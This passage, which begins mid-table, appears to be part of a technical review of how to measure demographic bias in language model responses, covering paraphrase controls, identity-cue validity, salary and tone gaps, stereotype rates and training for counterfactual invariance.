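| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

There is no good evidence that swapping gender changes the small model's diagnoses more than rewording a sentence does. Without the control, gender would seem to change one in seven of them. The large model did change significantly more answers after the gender swap than after rewording, though only by 1.4 percentage points. Readers can easily miss this difference because the paper's abstract gives only the small model's figures.

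Larger edits to a prompt tend to change more of a model's answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B make decisions about 100 patient descriptions, which GPT-5.2 had paraphrased to different degrees. When the share of changed tokens rose from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers rose from 6 to 14 percent on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 percent on whether the patient needed a visit. If researchers compared a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrites half the prompt, the swap would look harmless.

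A paraphrase can easily match the size of a one- or two-word edit. For gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. One of them changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache", a change of one token out of 58.

### Effects that exceed sampling noise but not paraphrasing

An earlier study used the MedPerturb dataset to argue that models' treatment decisions are sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two Llama 3.1 models. They edited 100 patient descriptions in four ways: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Across the four edits, three yes-or-no questions, two models and five measures of change, they ran 120 tests against the paraphrase control. Only five were significant after correction, all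 for colourful language in the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect.

*Measuring Semantic Sensitivity to Demographic Prompt Variants in Language Models* also compares the effect of each edit with sampling noise alone, using ten responses per prompt and a permutation test. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded the noise, including the gender swap on two of the three questions in the larger model. But 12 of those 14, including both gender results, were not significant on any measure under the paraphrase control. Using only the permutation test would have led to the conclusion that the larger model reacts to gender.

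The drop from 14 to 2 is only partly due to wording. The permutation test used sampled answers, while the most sensitive measures in the paraphrase comparison used the model's probabilities. The paraphrase comparison is also more demanding, since it requires an edit to change the answers more than another edit does. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much each difference contributes.

Another reason for caution is that even a small change in wording can alter the meaning of a medical description, by shifting the emphasis or making the patient sound less reliable. If the paraphrase does this, it sets too high a baseline for judging the effect of the identity edit. With only 100 descriptions, the study could also have missed modest effects. Yang and colleagues confirmed that their method detects a very large one. When they asked "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87 percent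 of one model's answers and 96 percent of the other's, far more than the paraphrase did.

### Small effects in a consistent direction

The same framework detected clear gender bias in a different task, in which two Qwen3 models classified the subjects of 4,472 biographies as professors or nurses. In the larger model, swapping the gender changed the classification only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the odds of "professor" over "nurse" by nearly 40 percent (about 0.5 in log-odds). This rarely changed the classification because the models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other.

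The bias was easy to detect because its direction was consistent. Suppose a paraphrase raises the recommended salary by $2,000 on half the prompts and lowers it by $2,000 on the rest, while changing "man" to "woman" lowers it by $2,000 every time. Both edits change the salary by the same amount, so a test that ignores direction finds no difference between them, even though the model tells women to ask for $2,000 less than men.

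This limits what we can conclude from another of their null results. DiscrimEval is a set of scenarios in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic comparisons was significant against the paraphrase control, but these tests compared only the size of the changes, so they could have missed a consistent shift in favour of one group.

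Measuring the direction of changes still requires a paraphrase control, because wording effects don't always cancel out. Yang and colleagues repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an old model, and compared the average probability of refusing treatment between groups of patients. Changing the patient's race or gender had a significant effect in 5 of 28 comparisons, while paraphrasing did in 18. Lacalamita (2026), in *PARSE*, found that typos and dialect moved three models' film recommendations toward higher-rated, more generic titles. The safest comparison is between the average signed changes after the identity edit and after a paraphrase.

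### Adapting the control to free text

The most powerful measures in Yang and colleagues' study compare the model's probabilities for each answer before and after an edit. They detect a drop in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, which a count of changed answers would miss. But many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and the probabilities for one token are of little use for evaluating a page of advice. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adds that multiple-choice answers and output probabilities can't fully test for unequal treatment, because bias can also appear in the tone of a response.

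For free text, we can use the excess distance instead. Each prompt needs three versions. In the career example, $W$ is the woman's prompt, $M$ is the same prompt with "man", and $W'$ is the woman's prompt with a different one-word change, such as "an offer to be a marketing manager" instead of "an offer to become a marketing manager". We collect ten responses to each version and compute, for prompt $q$,

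$$\Delta_q = \text{excess}_q(W, M) - \text{excess}_q(W, W')$$

The within-variant distance of $W$ is part of both terms and cancels out. The other two don't cancel, so $M$ and $W'$ both need repeated responses. Here is an invented study with five prompts:

| Prompt | Excess, woman and man | Excess, woman and paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Rash | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
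| Lease | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Exam plan | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Car loan | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Changing an unimportant word produces an effect three quarters as large as the apparent effect of gender. The difference of 0.01 between the two effects has a standard error of 0.009, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.16 in a paired t-test. If the standard deviation of the differences stayed at 0.02, the study would need about 25 prompts to detect an average difference of 0.01 with 80 percent power.

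Subtracting makes sense here because the expected excess is half the squared distance between the two mean embeddings. Suppose that the edit from "woman" to "man" moves the mean by $w + g$, where $w$ is the effect of changing a word and $g$ the effect of gender. Then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w + g\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|g\|^2 + w \cdot g$$

If the two effects have unrelated directions, the last term averages to about zero over many prompts. Subtracting the paraphrase's excess, which estimates $\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2$, leaves the part due to gender. A remainder of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of √0.02, or 0.14. Straight-line distances don't add this way, so subtracting them would give √0.08 − √0.06, or only 0.04.

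A single paraphrase may be unusually disruptive, so it is better to write several for each prompt and average their excess distances. Half should start from the man's version and half from the woman's, since neither is the natural baseline. Someone who doesn't know the results should check that each paraphrase still asks for the same thing.

The excess distance also ignores direction, the weakness shown in the salary example. Researchers can add a signed measure, such as the change in the share of responses that mention childcare. Suppose that share differs between the woman and the man by about 20 points in the same direction on most prompts, while paraphrasing raises it on some prompts and lowers it on others. Gender then explains the difference better than wording does, even if the distances are similar.

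### Testing against a whole set of rewordings

Acharyya and colleagues build the wording into the null hypothesis itself. An ordinary test asks whether two prompts have the same response distribution. Theirs starts from a set $Q_0$ of prompts that the researcher considers equivalent, and asks whether a new prompt $q'$ behaves like at least one of them:

$$H_0: \min_{q \in Q_0} d(P_{q'}, P_q) = 0$$

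This is a composite null hypothesis, because many distributions are consistent with it. In the career example, $Q_0$ would contain rewordings of the woman's prompt, and $q'$ would be the man's prompt.

Their results cover yes-or-no responses. The test draws $m$ rewordings from the set, collects $r$ responses to each, and calculates the share of "yes" responses for each rewording. It rejects the null hypothesis if the closest of these shares differs from the new prompt's share by more than a threshold $\epsilon$. Suppose the model recommends negotiating in 44, 50, 52 and 60 percent of responses to four rewordings of the woman's prompt, and the threshold is 5 points. If the share for the man's prompt is 56 percent, the closest rewording is 4 points away and the test does not reject the null hypothesis. If the man's share is 75 percent, the gap is 15 points and the test rejects it.

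With too few rewordings, the test could reject just because it missed the one that matches. If the true probabilities are known and spread evenly between $a$ and $b$, then under mild conditions on the threshold, a significance level of $\alpha$ requires at least

$$m \ge \frac{|\log \alpha|}{|\log(1 - \epsilon/(b - a))|}$$

For a range of 0.2, a threshold of 0.05 and a level of 0.05, that is 11 rewordings. In practice the probabilities have to be estimated. Acharyya and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows, the test's false positive rate still falls to the chosen level or below and its power approaches 1, provided that $r$ grows faster than $m^2$.

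They tried the test on the question about Fisher, with a set of rewordings that added "Professor", spelled out "Ronald" or replaced "statistician" with "biostatistician". The test now rarely flagged the dots in "R.A.", but it readily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist". It also detected a smaller change, to "geneticist", when the budget was large enough. However, their bound guaranteed a false positive rate below 10 percent only for budgets of at least two million responses. Collecting that many is feasible for one-word answers from a small model but not for pages of advice.

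The general formula allows for embeddings and any distance between distributions, but the proofs don't cover these cases. Extending them to free text would require a threshold, because distances are above zero even when nothing has changed. The theory also assumes the probabilities are spread evenly across the range, which wasn't true of the Fisher rewordings. Acharyya and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption and choosing the rewordings more efficiently.

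A bigger limitation for a fairness study is that the test can miss a gap that is the same in every wording. If the man's share is always 5 points below the woman's, but wording alone moves both by up to 20 points, most versions of his prompt will match some version of hers. Comparing the two prompts within each wording would show the gap.

A simpler test uses the same idea with far fewer responses. A researcher writes 20 rewordings of a prompt, puts "man" in one chosen at random and "woman" in the rest, and collects ten responses to each. The researcher then computes each prompt's average excess distance from the other 19. If the change of gender doesn't affect the model's responses, the "man" prompt is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 1/20, or 0.05, probability of being furthest from the others.

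### Do different cues measure the same thing?

Even with a paraphrase control, an experiment measures the effect of only one identity cue. Calling it the effect of race or gender assumes that another cue for the same group would give a similar result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested this assumption with the data on health, legal and salary advice described in section 1. They used two standards from psychology. Convergent validity requires different cues for the same group to produce similar changes, and discriminant validity requires the same kind of cue to produce different changes for different groups.

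Within each group, Black and White users, two lists of names with little overlap shifted responses from the no-cue response in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. Shifts from names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, but those from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. The cues therefore only partly met the first standard, that different cues for the same identity should have similar effects. They did worse on the second, that cues for different identities should have different effects, because the shifts from Black and White names also correlated at about 0.99.

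One explanation is that the model often didn't connect the cue with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer the race of each user:

| Cue | Black users identified as Black | Correlation between shifts for Black and White users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 0.89 |
| Dialect | 14.8% | no separate White version |
| Name | 4.8–11.5% | 0.99 |
| Earlier dialogue | 0.1–1.7% | 0.99 |

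When asked about race, the model answered "White" for nearly everyone unless the prompt stated otherwise. An audit that finds no difference between names may therefore show only that the model did not infer race from them. A name can also affect a model's advice even when the model's answer about race doesn't match the name, so these percentages are a rough guide to what affects its advice.

The correlations may be misleading too. Every shift is measured from the same baseline, the response without a cue, so any random error in the baseline appears in every shift. If no cue had any effect, averaging over 100 names would remove almost all the noise from the responses with names but none from the baseline, and two sets of names would still correlate at about 0.99. Dialect, with only one version of each prompt, would correlate with names at about 0.7. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.49,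 so dialect does seem to change the answers in its own way. The 0.99 for Black and White names is much weaker evidence, because shared noise could produce it.

Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem because the baseline cancels out, but the results were inconsistent. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users got favourable answers more often than White users with some cues and less often with others.

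Weeber and colleagues found the same instability with six cues, seven models and about 10.5 million responses. They tested each cue on 24 combinations of a task and an attribute such as age or gender. Groups differed significantly in one of the 24 combinations when the cue was a name in the system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation), in 20 when it was an explicit statement in the user's message, and in nine when it was real people's earlier conversations. Only two of those nine showed exactly the same differences with any other cue.

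Their correlations between cues were nevertheless high, from 0.91 to 0.96. But they correlated the answers instead of the shifts. Most of the agreement therefore comes from differences between the questions, since a model recommends a doctor for some symptoms and not others, whoever is asking.

Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of identity as a request to tailor the answer. People rarely introduce themselves as "a 35-year-old woman" before asking about a lease, so tests with such statements may overstate how much identity affects the answers ordinary users get. The wording of the statement also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares ways of instructing a model to adopt an identity. Weeber and colleagues cite its finding that the wording of the instruction strongly affects how stereotyped the responses are.

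### What a name conveys

Researchers like names because products such as ChatGPT often store them, and because a name fits into a prompt without drawing attention to race or gender. But a name also suggests an age, a region and often a social class. Tonneau and colleagues cite research showing that racially distinctive names in the United States signal class as well as race.

Suppose a model ignores race but recommends $100,000 to users whose names it associates with poorer families and $105,000 to everyone else. If 80 percent of the Black names in a study and 20 percent of the White names suggest a poorer family, the average recommendation is $101,000 for Black names and $104,000 for White names. The whole $3,000 gap comes from class, though the study would probably report it as racial bias.

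Whether this is a mistake depends on the question. If we want to know how the model treats people with these names, the $3,000 is the right answer, because real users can't separate their race from the other things their name suggests. If we want to know why the model treats them this way, or predict what would happen when users state their race, we need names that vary in race and class independently. A paraphrase control doesn't help, since it removes the effect of changing a word but not the effect of everything else the name suggests.

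To choose names for each group, Weeber and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina and accepted a name only if at least 90 percent of the people with that name belonged to the group. They chose five names per group and controlled for the other two attributes they studied, so that, for example, the Black and White names didn't differ in typical gender or age. The records cover only one American state, and the same names may have different associations elsewhere.

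Some identities have no suitable names. To represent non-binary users, Weeber and colleagues chose names common to men and women, but they point out that such a name doesn't make someone non-binary, and label these results "unisex". Names showed no significant differences for this group, whereas explicit statements often did. The name results therefore don't show that models treat non-binary users the same as everyone else.

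### When the wording is the identity cue

A paraphrase control treats the effect of wording as a nuisance. But with dialect, the wording conveys the identity, so subtracting its effect would remove what we want to measure. A model that gives worse advice to people who write in African American English disadvantages them whether or not it has inferred their race.

In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) had a Llama model rewrite each request as if a White woman, a White man, a Black woman or a Black man had asked it, with five versions per group. Another model responded to the rewrites, and an encoder turned the responses into embeddings, which the researchers sorted into four clusters of similar meaning. They then compared how often each group's responses fell into each cluster. The largest divergence between two groups was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means identical shares.

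*Measuring Semantic Sensitivity to Demographic Prompt Variants in Language Models* reduces the gaps between groups by removing signs of style and identity from the prompts, which it calls prompt neutralization, and by taking a majority vote over several responses. The largest divergence fell from 0.28 to about 0.22. Some of this drop may reflect less sampling noise rather than smaller differences between groups, because sampling noise alone keeps the divergence above zero and a majority vote reduces that noise. Splitting one group's responses at random and measuring the divergence between the halves would show how much of each figure is noise.

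The bigger problem is that the study tested a model's stereotypes of how people write. In one example, the version attributed to a Black woman begins with "Hey girl" and contains "edumacation" and "boo", while the version attributed to a White man is in formal English. Few people of any group would write to a chatbot like this. The study shows that one model reacts to another model's caricatures, but not that it serves Black women worse.

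Each source of more realistic phrasings has drawbacks. Tonneau and colleagues used a model to translate standard English prompts into African American English and had a native speaker check the results. Translation keeps the request the same, but many Black Americans don't use the dialect and some of its speakers aren't Black. Real people's conversations are more authentic but differ in topic and length. In the same study, adding earlier dialogue raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, and reading level predicted the model's answers even after accounting for race.

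The useful control for dialect is another style change of about the same size that isn't associated with the group, such as typos. Lacalamita found that typos and dialect both altered models' responses considerably, while rewriting individual points of grammar had little effect. If dialect changes the advice no more than typos do, the model probably reacts to any departure from standard spelling and grammar. Speakers of the dialect would still be affected more often than others, but the remedy would be to make the model less sensitive to style in general.

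Neutralizing prompts is a riskier remedy. In their second dataset, Zhong and colleagues replaced phrases such as "Jewish physicist" with "physicist". The model then responds to a different request, and the groups' responses become more alike partly because the prompts have lost some content.

### The "default persona" without a paraphrase control

Tan and Lee measured the distance between the response to a baseline prompt, which stated no identities, and the responses to prompts that did. They took the identity with the smallest distance to be the model's default. Each identity prompt added words to the baseline, usually a label for each of the two characters. Adding any two labels would change the response somewhat, so the distances of about 0.1 to 0.2 can't be attributed to identity without a control.

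A placebo label would provide a baseline. Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, asked models to rate how polite or offensive texts were, and included prompts such as "you are an annotator who lives in house number 5". The equivalent for Tan and Lee's scenarios would be to describe Blake as "a left-handed person who is meticulous". If this moved the response by 0.10 and "a middle-aged person" also moved it by 0.10, the age label would have no measurable effect beyond that of adding a label.

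Placebos would also help to interpret the spread between identities, which Tan and Lee call implicit bias. If labels such as "left-handed" and "right-handed" produced as much spread as the religions do, we would have no reason to call the spread between religions a bias. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024), a study of personas, makes a similar comparison by dividing the standard deviation of refusal rates within each category of persona by the standard deviation within a control category.

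Label length doesn't explain the rankings. "Middle-aged person" is no shorter than "old person", yet it usually gave the smaller distance, and the religions are all single words. Researchers can rule out length altogether by choosing single-token identities, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) does. Familiarity is harder to rule out. "Mentally disabled person" and "ugly-looking person" are blunt phrases that people rarely use to introduce someone, and they may have moved the responses partly for that reason. Testing several labels for the same identity would show how much the responses depend on the phrase.

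None of these controls can distinguish a trait the model assumes from one it ignores, because stating either would change nothing. Telling them apart requires scenarios in which the trait matters. Suppose Alex asks Blake to help carry a sofa upstairs, and the model's replies differ clearly between an able-bodied Blake and one who uses a wheelchair. If the replies with no stated identity match those for an able-bodied Blake, and adding a placebo label doesn't change them, the model has assumed that Blake is able-bodied.

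## When a difference in meaning is a difference in treatment

A paraphrase control can show that an identity cue changed a model's advice, but not whether the change was unfair. Consider three invented results with the same excess distance:

| Request | How the responses differ | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-year-old and a 60-year-old ask which health screenings they need | Only the 60-year-old reads about colon cancer screening | 0.05 |
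| A woman and a man ask how to request a raise | The advice is the same, but the tone is warmer for her | 0.05 |
| A woman and a man ask what salary to request | The figure is $105,000 for her and $120,000 for him | 0.05 |

The first difference is medically appropriate, because the risk of colon cancer rises with age. The second might please the woman, patronise her or escape her notice. The third could cost her thousands of dollars a year. Semantic distance also doesn't show which figure is higher, so the distance in the third case would be the same if she had received the higher one.

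A high similarity score can hide a serious difference too. If two responses contain 20 claims each and agree on everything except the salary, FiSCo's default score is 38/40, or 0.95. Two other responses might share only 12 of their 20 claims and score 0.6, even though the other eight in each are interchangeable tips on preparing for the meeting. Xu and colleagues designed FiSCo partly to catch a sharply different claim in largely similar responses, but the score gives every claim the same weight. If the salaries differ every time, a significance test may detect the difference, but it won't show that this difference matters more than differences in the tips.

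### Should answers depend on identity?

Xu and colleagues consider a model biased on a question whenever its responses for the two groups differ meaningfully. By that standard, the screening advice is biased. The standard is easier to defend for the career example, where gender has no bearing on what the job is worth.

One objection is that the model may be predicting what users want. Women may on average value flexible hours more than men do, so advice that emphasises flexibility could suit more women. Born and colleagues reply that even an accurate average doesn't justify assumptions about someone who has said nothing about her preferences. Economists call such assumptions statistical discrimination. Born and colleagues add that preferences depend on circumstances, and cite research suggesting that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly terms move closer together when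 people see the long-term cost in pay.

Eloundou and colleagues argue against varying answers by name on more practical grounds, since a name doesn't reliably reveal a person's gender or race. But they also acknowledge that personalization could make answers more useful on average. In their example, a model recommends an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name, who might find this helpful or might resent the assumption.

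On the opposing view, equal treatment sometimes requires attention to group differences. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives the example of an employer that bans headwear. American law generally requires the employer to make reasonable exceptions for religious practice, so a correct answer about the ban has to treat a hijab differently from a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in that paper and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences.

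Their own benchmarks contain 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Half require the model to distinguish between two groups, and half require it to treat them the same. Let $n$ be the number of questions that require a distinction, $c$ the number of these that the model answers correctly, and $w$ the number of equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{ContextAware} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

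The first score is low if the model overlooks relevant differences, and the second is low if it makes distinctions where it shouldn't. Both are needed because a model could get a perfect first score by always singling out the disadvantaged group. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, both now superseded, scored at least 0.95 on popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on these newer ones. Telling larger models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their DiffAware scores.

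More recent models can react the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna on whether particular occupations should make a special effort to recruit Black or White Americans. Its DiffAware score was 76.8 percent. When they asked again and told it to avoid bias and stereotypes, the score fell to 4.8 percent. Asking again without any instruction appears to have lowered it only to 63.1 percent. (The paper's table of DiffAware scores lists this figure under another prompt, but that labelling is impossible given the accuracy figures.)

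Zhang and colleagues suggest that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when a question is complicated. To prevent this, they have the model decide whether group membership is relevant before it answers. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's DiffAware score to 89.7 percent, but the model judged group membership relevant for 96.7 percent of the questions, when it was relevant for only half. Its overall accuracy fell from 60.4 to 51.9 percent. These figures imply that its ContextAware score fell from about 58 to 51 percent, so the model had mostly switched from defaulting to equal treatment to defaulting to different treatment.

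The "correct" answers to these recruitment questions also depend on the view that affirmative action is justified when a group is underrepresented. Someone who rejects affirmative action would score the same responses differently. Wang and colleagues therefore separate factual questions from those that depend on values, and generally advise against averaging scores across their benchmarks.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because people on both sides can agree that cooking instructions shouldn't depend on race and that a screening schedule should depend on age. Researchers can make these judgements explicit by labelling each prompt before they collect responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* uses three labels for its 2,582 pairs of prompts:

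- **Invariant** (1,737 pairs): both people should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions.
- **Dependent** (379 pairs): the answer has to differ, for example because the attribute changes a health risk, or because the user asks for notable female filmmakers in one version and male ones in the other.
- **Agnostic** (466 pairs): either approach is reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

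A large distance is a warning sign under the first label and may be a good sign under the second. Some labels will be controversial, but readers can at least see and dispute them.

### Outcomes that have a direction

The simplest signed measure is the outcome itself, such as the man's recommended salary minus the woman's.

In a second experiment, Born and colleagues sent 80,000 requests to four models, using first names and pronouns to convey gender. All four recommended higher salaries to men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest average gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the largest, at $15,915. The average across models was $5,820, but it depends heavily on how much weight each model gets, so Born and colleagues emphasise the consistent direction of the gap instead. The salary ranges recommended to men were also wider, by $919 to $6,892.

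Taking absolute values also loses the direction of a difference. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) reports average gender gaps of about 1 percent or less in older models' salary recommendations. The paper averages absolute gaps across occupations, so gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Chance differences add up in the same way.

It helps if the prompt specifies everything else that affects the outcome. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asks for an opening salary for junior and senior jobs in five fields, and sets the location to Denver and the year to 2024. Without these details, some of the variation would come from the model's assumptions about the job.

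The sign of a difference doesn't always show which group got the better answer. Suppose a model advises 70 percent of women and 50 percent of men with the same symptoms to see a doctor. If the symptoms are serious, the model is failing more of the men, but if they are trivial, it is sending more of the women to unnecessary appointments. Telling these cases apart requires a medical judgement about the symptoms, preferably made before anyone looks at the responses.

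Differences in priorities are even harder to judge, because there may be no single correct order. Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 employment terms. Ten ranked significantly higher for women, led by remote work and parental leave, and 14 ranked higher for men, led by stock options and relocation assistance. To interpret the pattern, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregivers, the more the models tended to favour it for women (a rank correlation with a magnitude of 0.71). This shows that the advice follows traditional roles. Whether it leaves women worse off depends on what users do with it, which the study didn't test.

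### Quality ratings without the identity

When a response contains no number to compare, researchers can have people or a model rate its quality. Distance did not reliably predict quality in Tan and Lee's study, so it cannot replace these ratings. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate ChatGPT's responses on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness and tone. They found no significant differences by gender or race.

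The model judging the responses shouldn't know which group each one was for. When Eloundou and colleagues gave GPT-4o this information, it labeled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often applied the same label after they swapped the groups, so its judgments contradicted each other. They then hid which group had received each response and asked which response, if either, would be stereotypical for each group.

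*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* gives more direct evidence that identity can affect a rating. The researchers had a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score responses, score identical responses to two versions of a prompt. The model scored the response higher with the prompt that mentioned a white person in 69 percent of race comparisons, and with the prompt that mentioned a man in 74 percent of gender comparisons. A study that used these ratings could find a gap in quality between two identical sets of responses.

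But when the user's identity is hidden, a judge can't tell that a response to a 60-year-old should have mentioned colon cancer screening. Blind ratings therefore suit prompts labeled "invariant". For dependent prompts, the judge needs to know the relevant attribute, and a medical guideline or other outside standard is safer than a general impression of quality.

### The interaction audit: tone in career advice

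In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) looked for differences in tone among responses to the same request. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and put a statement such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" before each one. The statements covered eight identities, combining two ages, two genders and two nationalities (US-born or immigrant). They sent every version once to GPT-4 and once to Llama 3.1 70B, both since superseded, at a temperature of 0.2. A required format kept responses to roughly 150 words.

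Neither model refused any request. The researchers then measured how positive each response was and counted words from three lists: hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", polite expressions, and discouraging terms. These are the largest differences they report as significant:

| Model and measure | Lower average | Higher average | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, hedging | 0.40 (older US-born women) | 0.73 (younger US-born men) | 0.012 |
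| GPT-4, hedging | 0.40 (older US-born women) | 0.77 (younger immigrant men) | 0.033 |
| Llama, sentiment | 0.55 (older immigrant women) | 0.75 (younger immigrant men) | 0.047 |

The paper defines hedging as a rate per 100 words, but every average it lists is a multiple of 1/30, so the averages appear to be counts per response. If so, GPT-4 used 12 hedges in its 30 responses to older US-born women and 22 or 23 in those to younger men, a difference of about one hedge for every three responses.

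The evidence that identity caused these differences is weak. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so two models and four measures give 224 comparisons. At the 5 percent level, about 11 would be significant by chance. The p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the smallest, 0.012, is well above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0018 for even one set of 28 pairs. Each prompt and identity also has only one response, so responses to the same variant cannot be compared. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

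The design allows one test for each attribute, which would be better than comparing pairs because each test would use all 240 responses from a model and far fewer comparisons would be needed. GPT-4's hedging score averages 0.68 for the four younger identities and 0.48 for the four older ones, while men and women differ by only 0.07 and the two nationalities by 0.05. If the pattern is real, it is mostly an age difference, although the paper emphasises younger men. Llama shows almost no age difference, with averages of 0.32 for the younger identities and 0.31 for the older ones.

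Even a reliable difference in hedging would need interpretation. Fewer hedges may make advice easier to act on, but "you might ask for more" is more honest than "you will get more" when the outcome is uncertain. To find out whether users lose anything, researchers would have to show people the responses and measure how much they trust the advice or what they decide to do.

### First-person fairness: a net rate of stereotypes

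Eloundou and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for any ChatGPT request. They took about 1.1 million real requests, sorted most of them into 66 tasks such as writing a story or a résumé, and generated responses for users with different names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of responses, one for each group, with the group labels hidden.

For each prompt, they subtract the rate at which the pair reverses a harmful stereotype from the rate at which it fits one. Return to the request for "ECE" projects, which could mean education or engineering. Let $p$ be the probability that a woman gets education projects and $q$ the probability that a man does. If the judge considers "education for her, engineering for him" the stereotype, the net rate is

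$$p(1 - q) - (1 - p)q = p - q$$

If both probabilities are 0.5, a quarter of pairs fit the stereotype and a quarter reverse it, so the net rate is correctly zero. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the rates are 0.36 and 0.16, and the net rate is 0.20. The excess distance for the same yes-or-no difference would be 0.2², or 0.04. The net rate removes sampling noise on average, keeps the direction, and doesn't shrink small differences by squaring them.

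For gender, the net rate was below 0.1 percent on random requests for all six models tested. It was highest for open-ended tasks, which an average over all requests would not have shown. On "write a story", GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent, while every other model stayed below 1 percent on every task.

The results for gender are more trustworthy than those for race. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating for gender stereotypes, but at 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White users, 0.67 for Black and White users and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users.

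The measure counts a difference only if the judge recognises it as a harmful stereotype. A lower salary figure with no explanation might not qualify, even if it appeared every time. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* raises the further objection that the study applies the same test to every task without specifying where a difference would be justified.

To find differences nobody had thought to look for, Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4o read small batches of responses and propose features that might distinguish the groups, such as "uses simpler language". GPT-4o then labelled a large set of responses for each feature, and the researchers kept the features that differed significantly between groups after a Bonferroni correction. With up to 100,000 prompts, this method can detect gaps of less than 1 percentage point. But people often disagreed with the labels.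 For "uses simpler language", the correlation with human ratings was only 0.48, so a significant difference may be one that no user would notice.

### Training a model to give equivalent answers

If measurement reveals an unjustified difference, developers can train the model to reduce it. The obvious method is to make the responses to both prompt variants as similar as possible. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study from Meta and academic researchers, explains why this is the wrong target. Two responses can use different words for the same advice, and names and pronouns should differ. Let $H(Y)$ stand for the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of a response $Y$. For prompt variants $x$ and $x'$, the requirement is

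$$P(H(Y) = h \mid x) \approx P(H(Y) = h \mid x') \quad \text{for every } h$$

Nobody can compute $H$ for arbitrary text, so the researchers use the score from a reward model instead. This introduces the problem described above, that the reward model itself reacts to identity. Their solution is to score both sets of responses under the same prompt. They take the responses to the man, swap the gendered words, and score them under the woman's prompt next to the responses she actually received. They do the same in reverse under the man's prompt. The penalty is

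$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{r}_x - \bar{r}^{\,\text{swap}}_x\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{r}_{x'} - \bar{r}^{\,\text{swap}}_{x'}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward of the responses written for that prompt and $\bar{r}^{\,\text{swap}}$ that of the converted responses from the other one. Suppose that under the woman's prompt, her own responses average 9.2 and the man's converted ones average 10.0. Under the man's prompt, his own average 10.4 and hers average 10.0. The penalty is ½ × 0.8² + ½ × 0.4², or 0.40. If the reward model gave every response under the man's prompt an extra point, the penalty would stay the same.

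The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, on conversations that never mention people, which left it nearly insensitive to identity but not very helpful. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and learns to favour those that a reward model scores highly. This made it more helpful and more biased, partly because the reward model gave higher scores to responses tailored to the group in the prompt.

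By contrast, Eloundou and colleagues found that biases in OpenAI's models were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before it. The two studies also differed in their starting models and rewards, and one stated the identity while the other conveyed it through a name. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase or reduce bias, depending on what it rewards.

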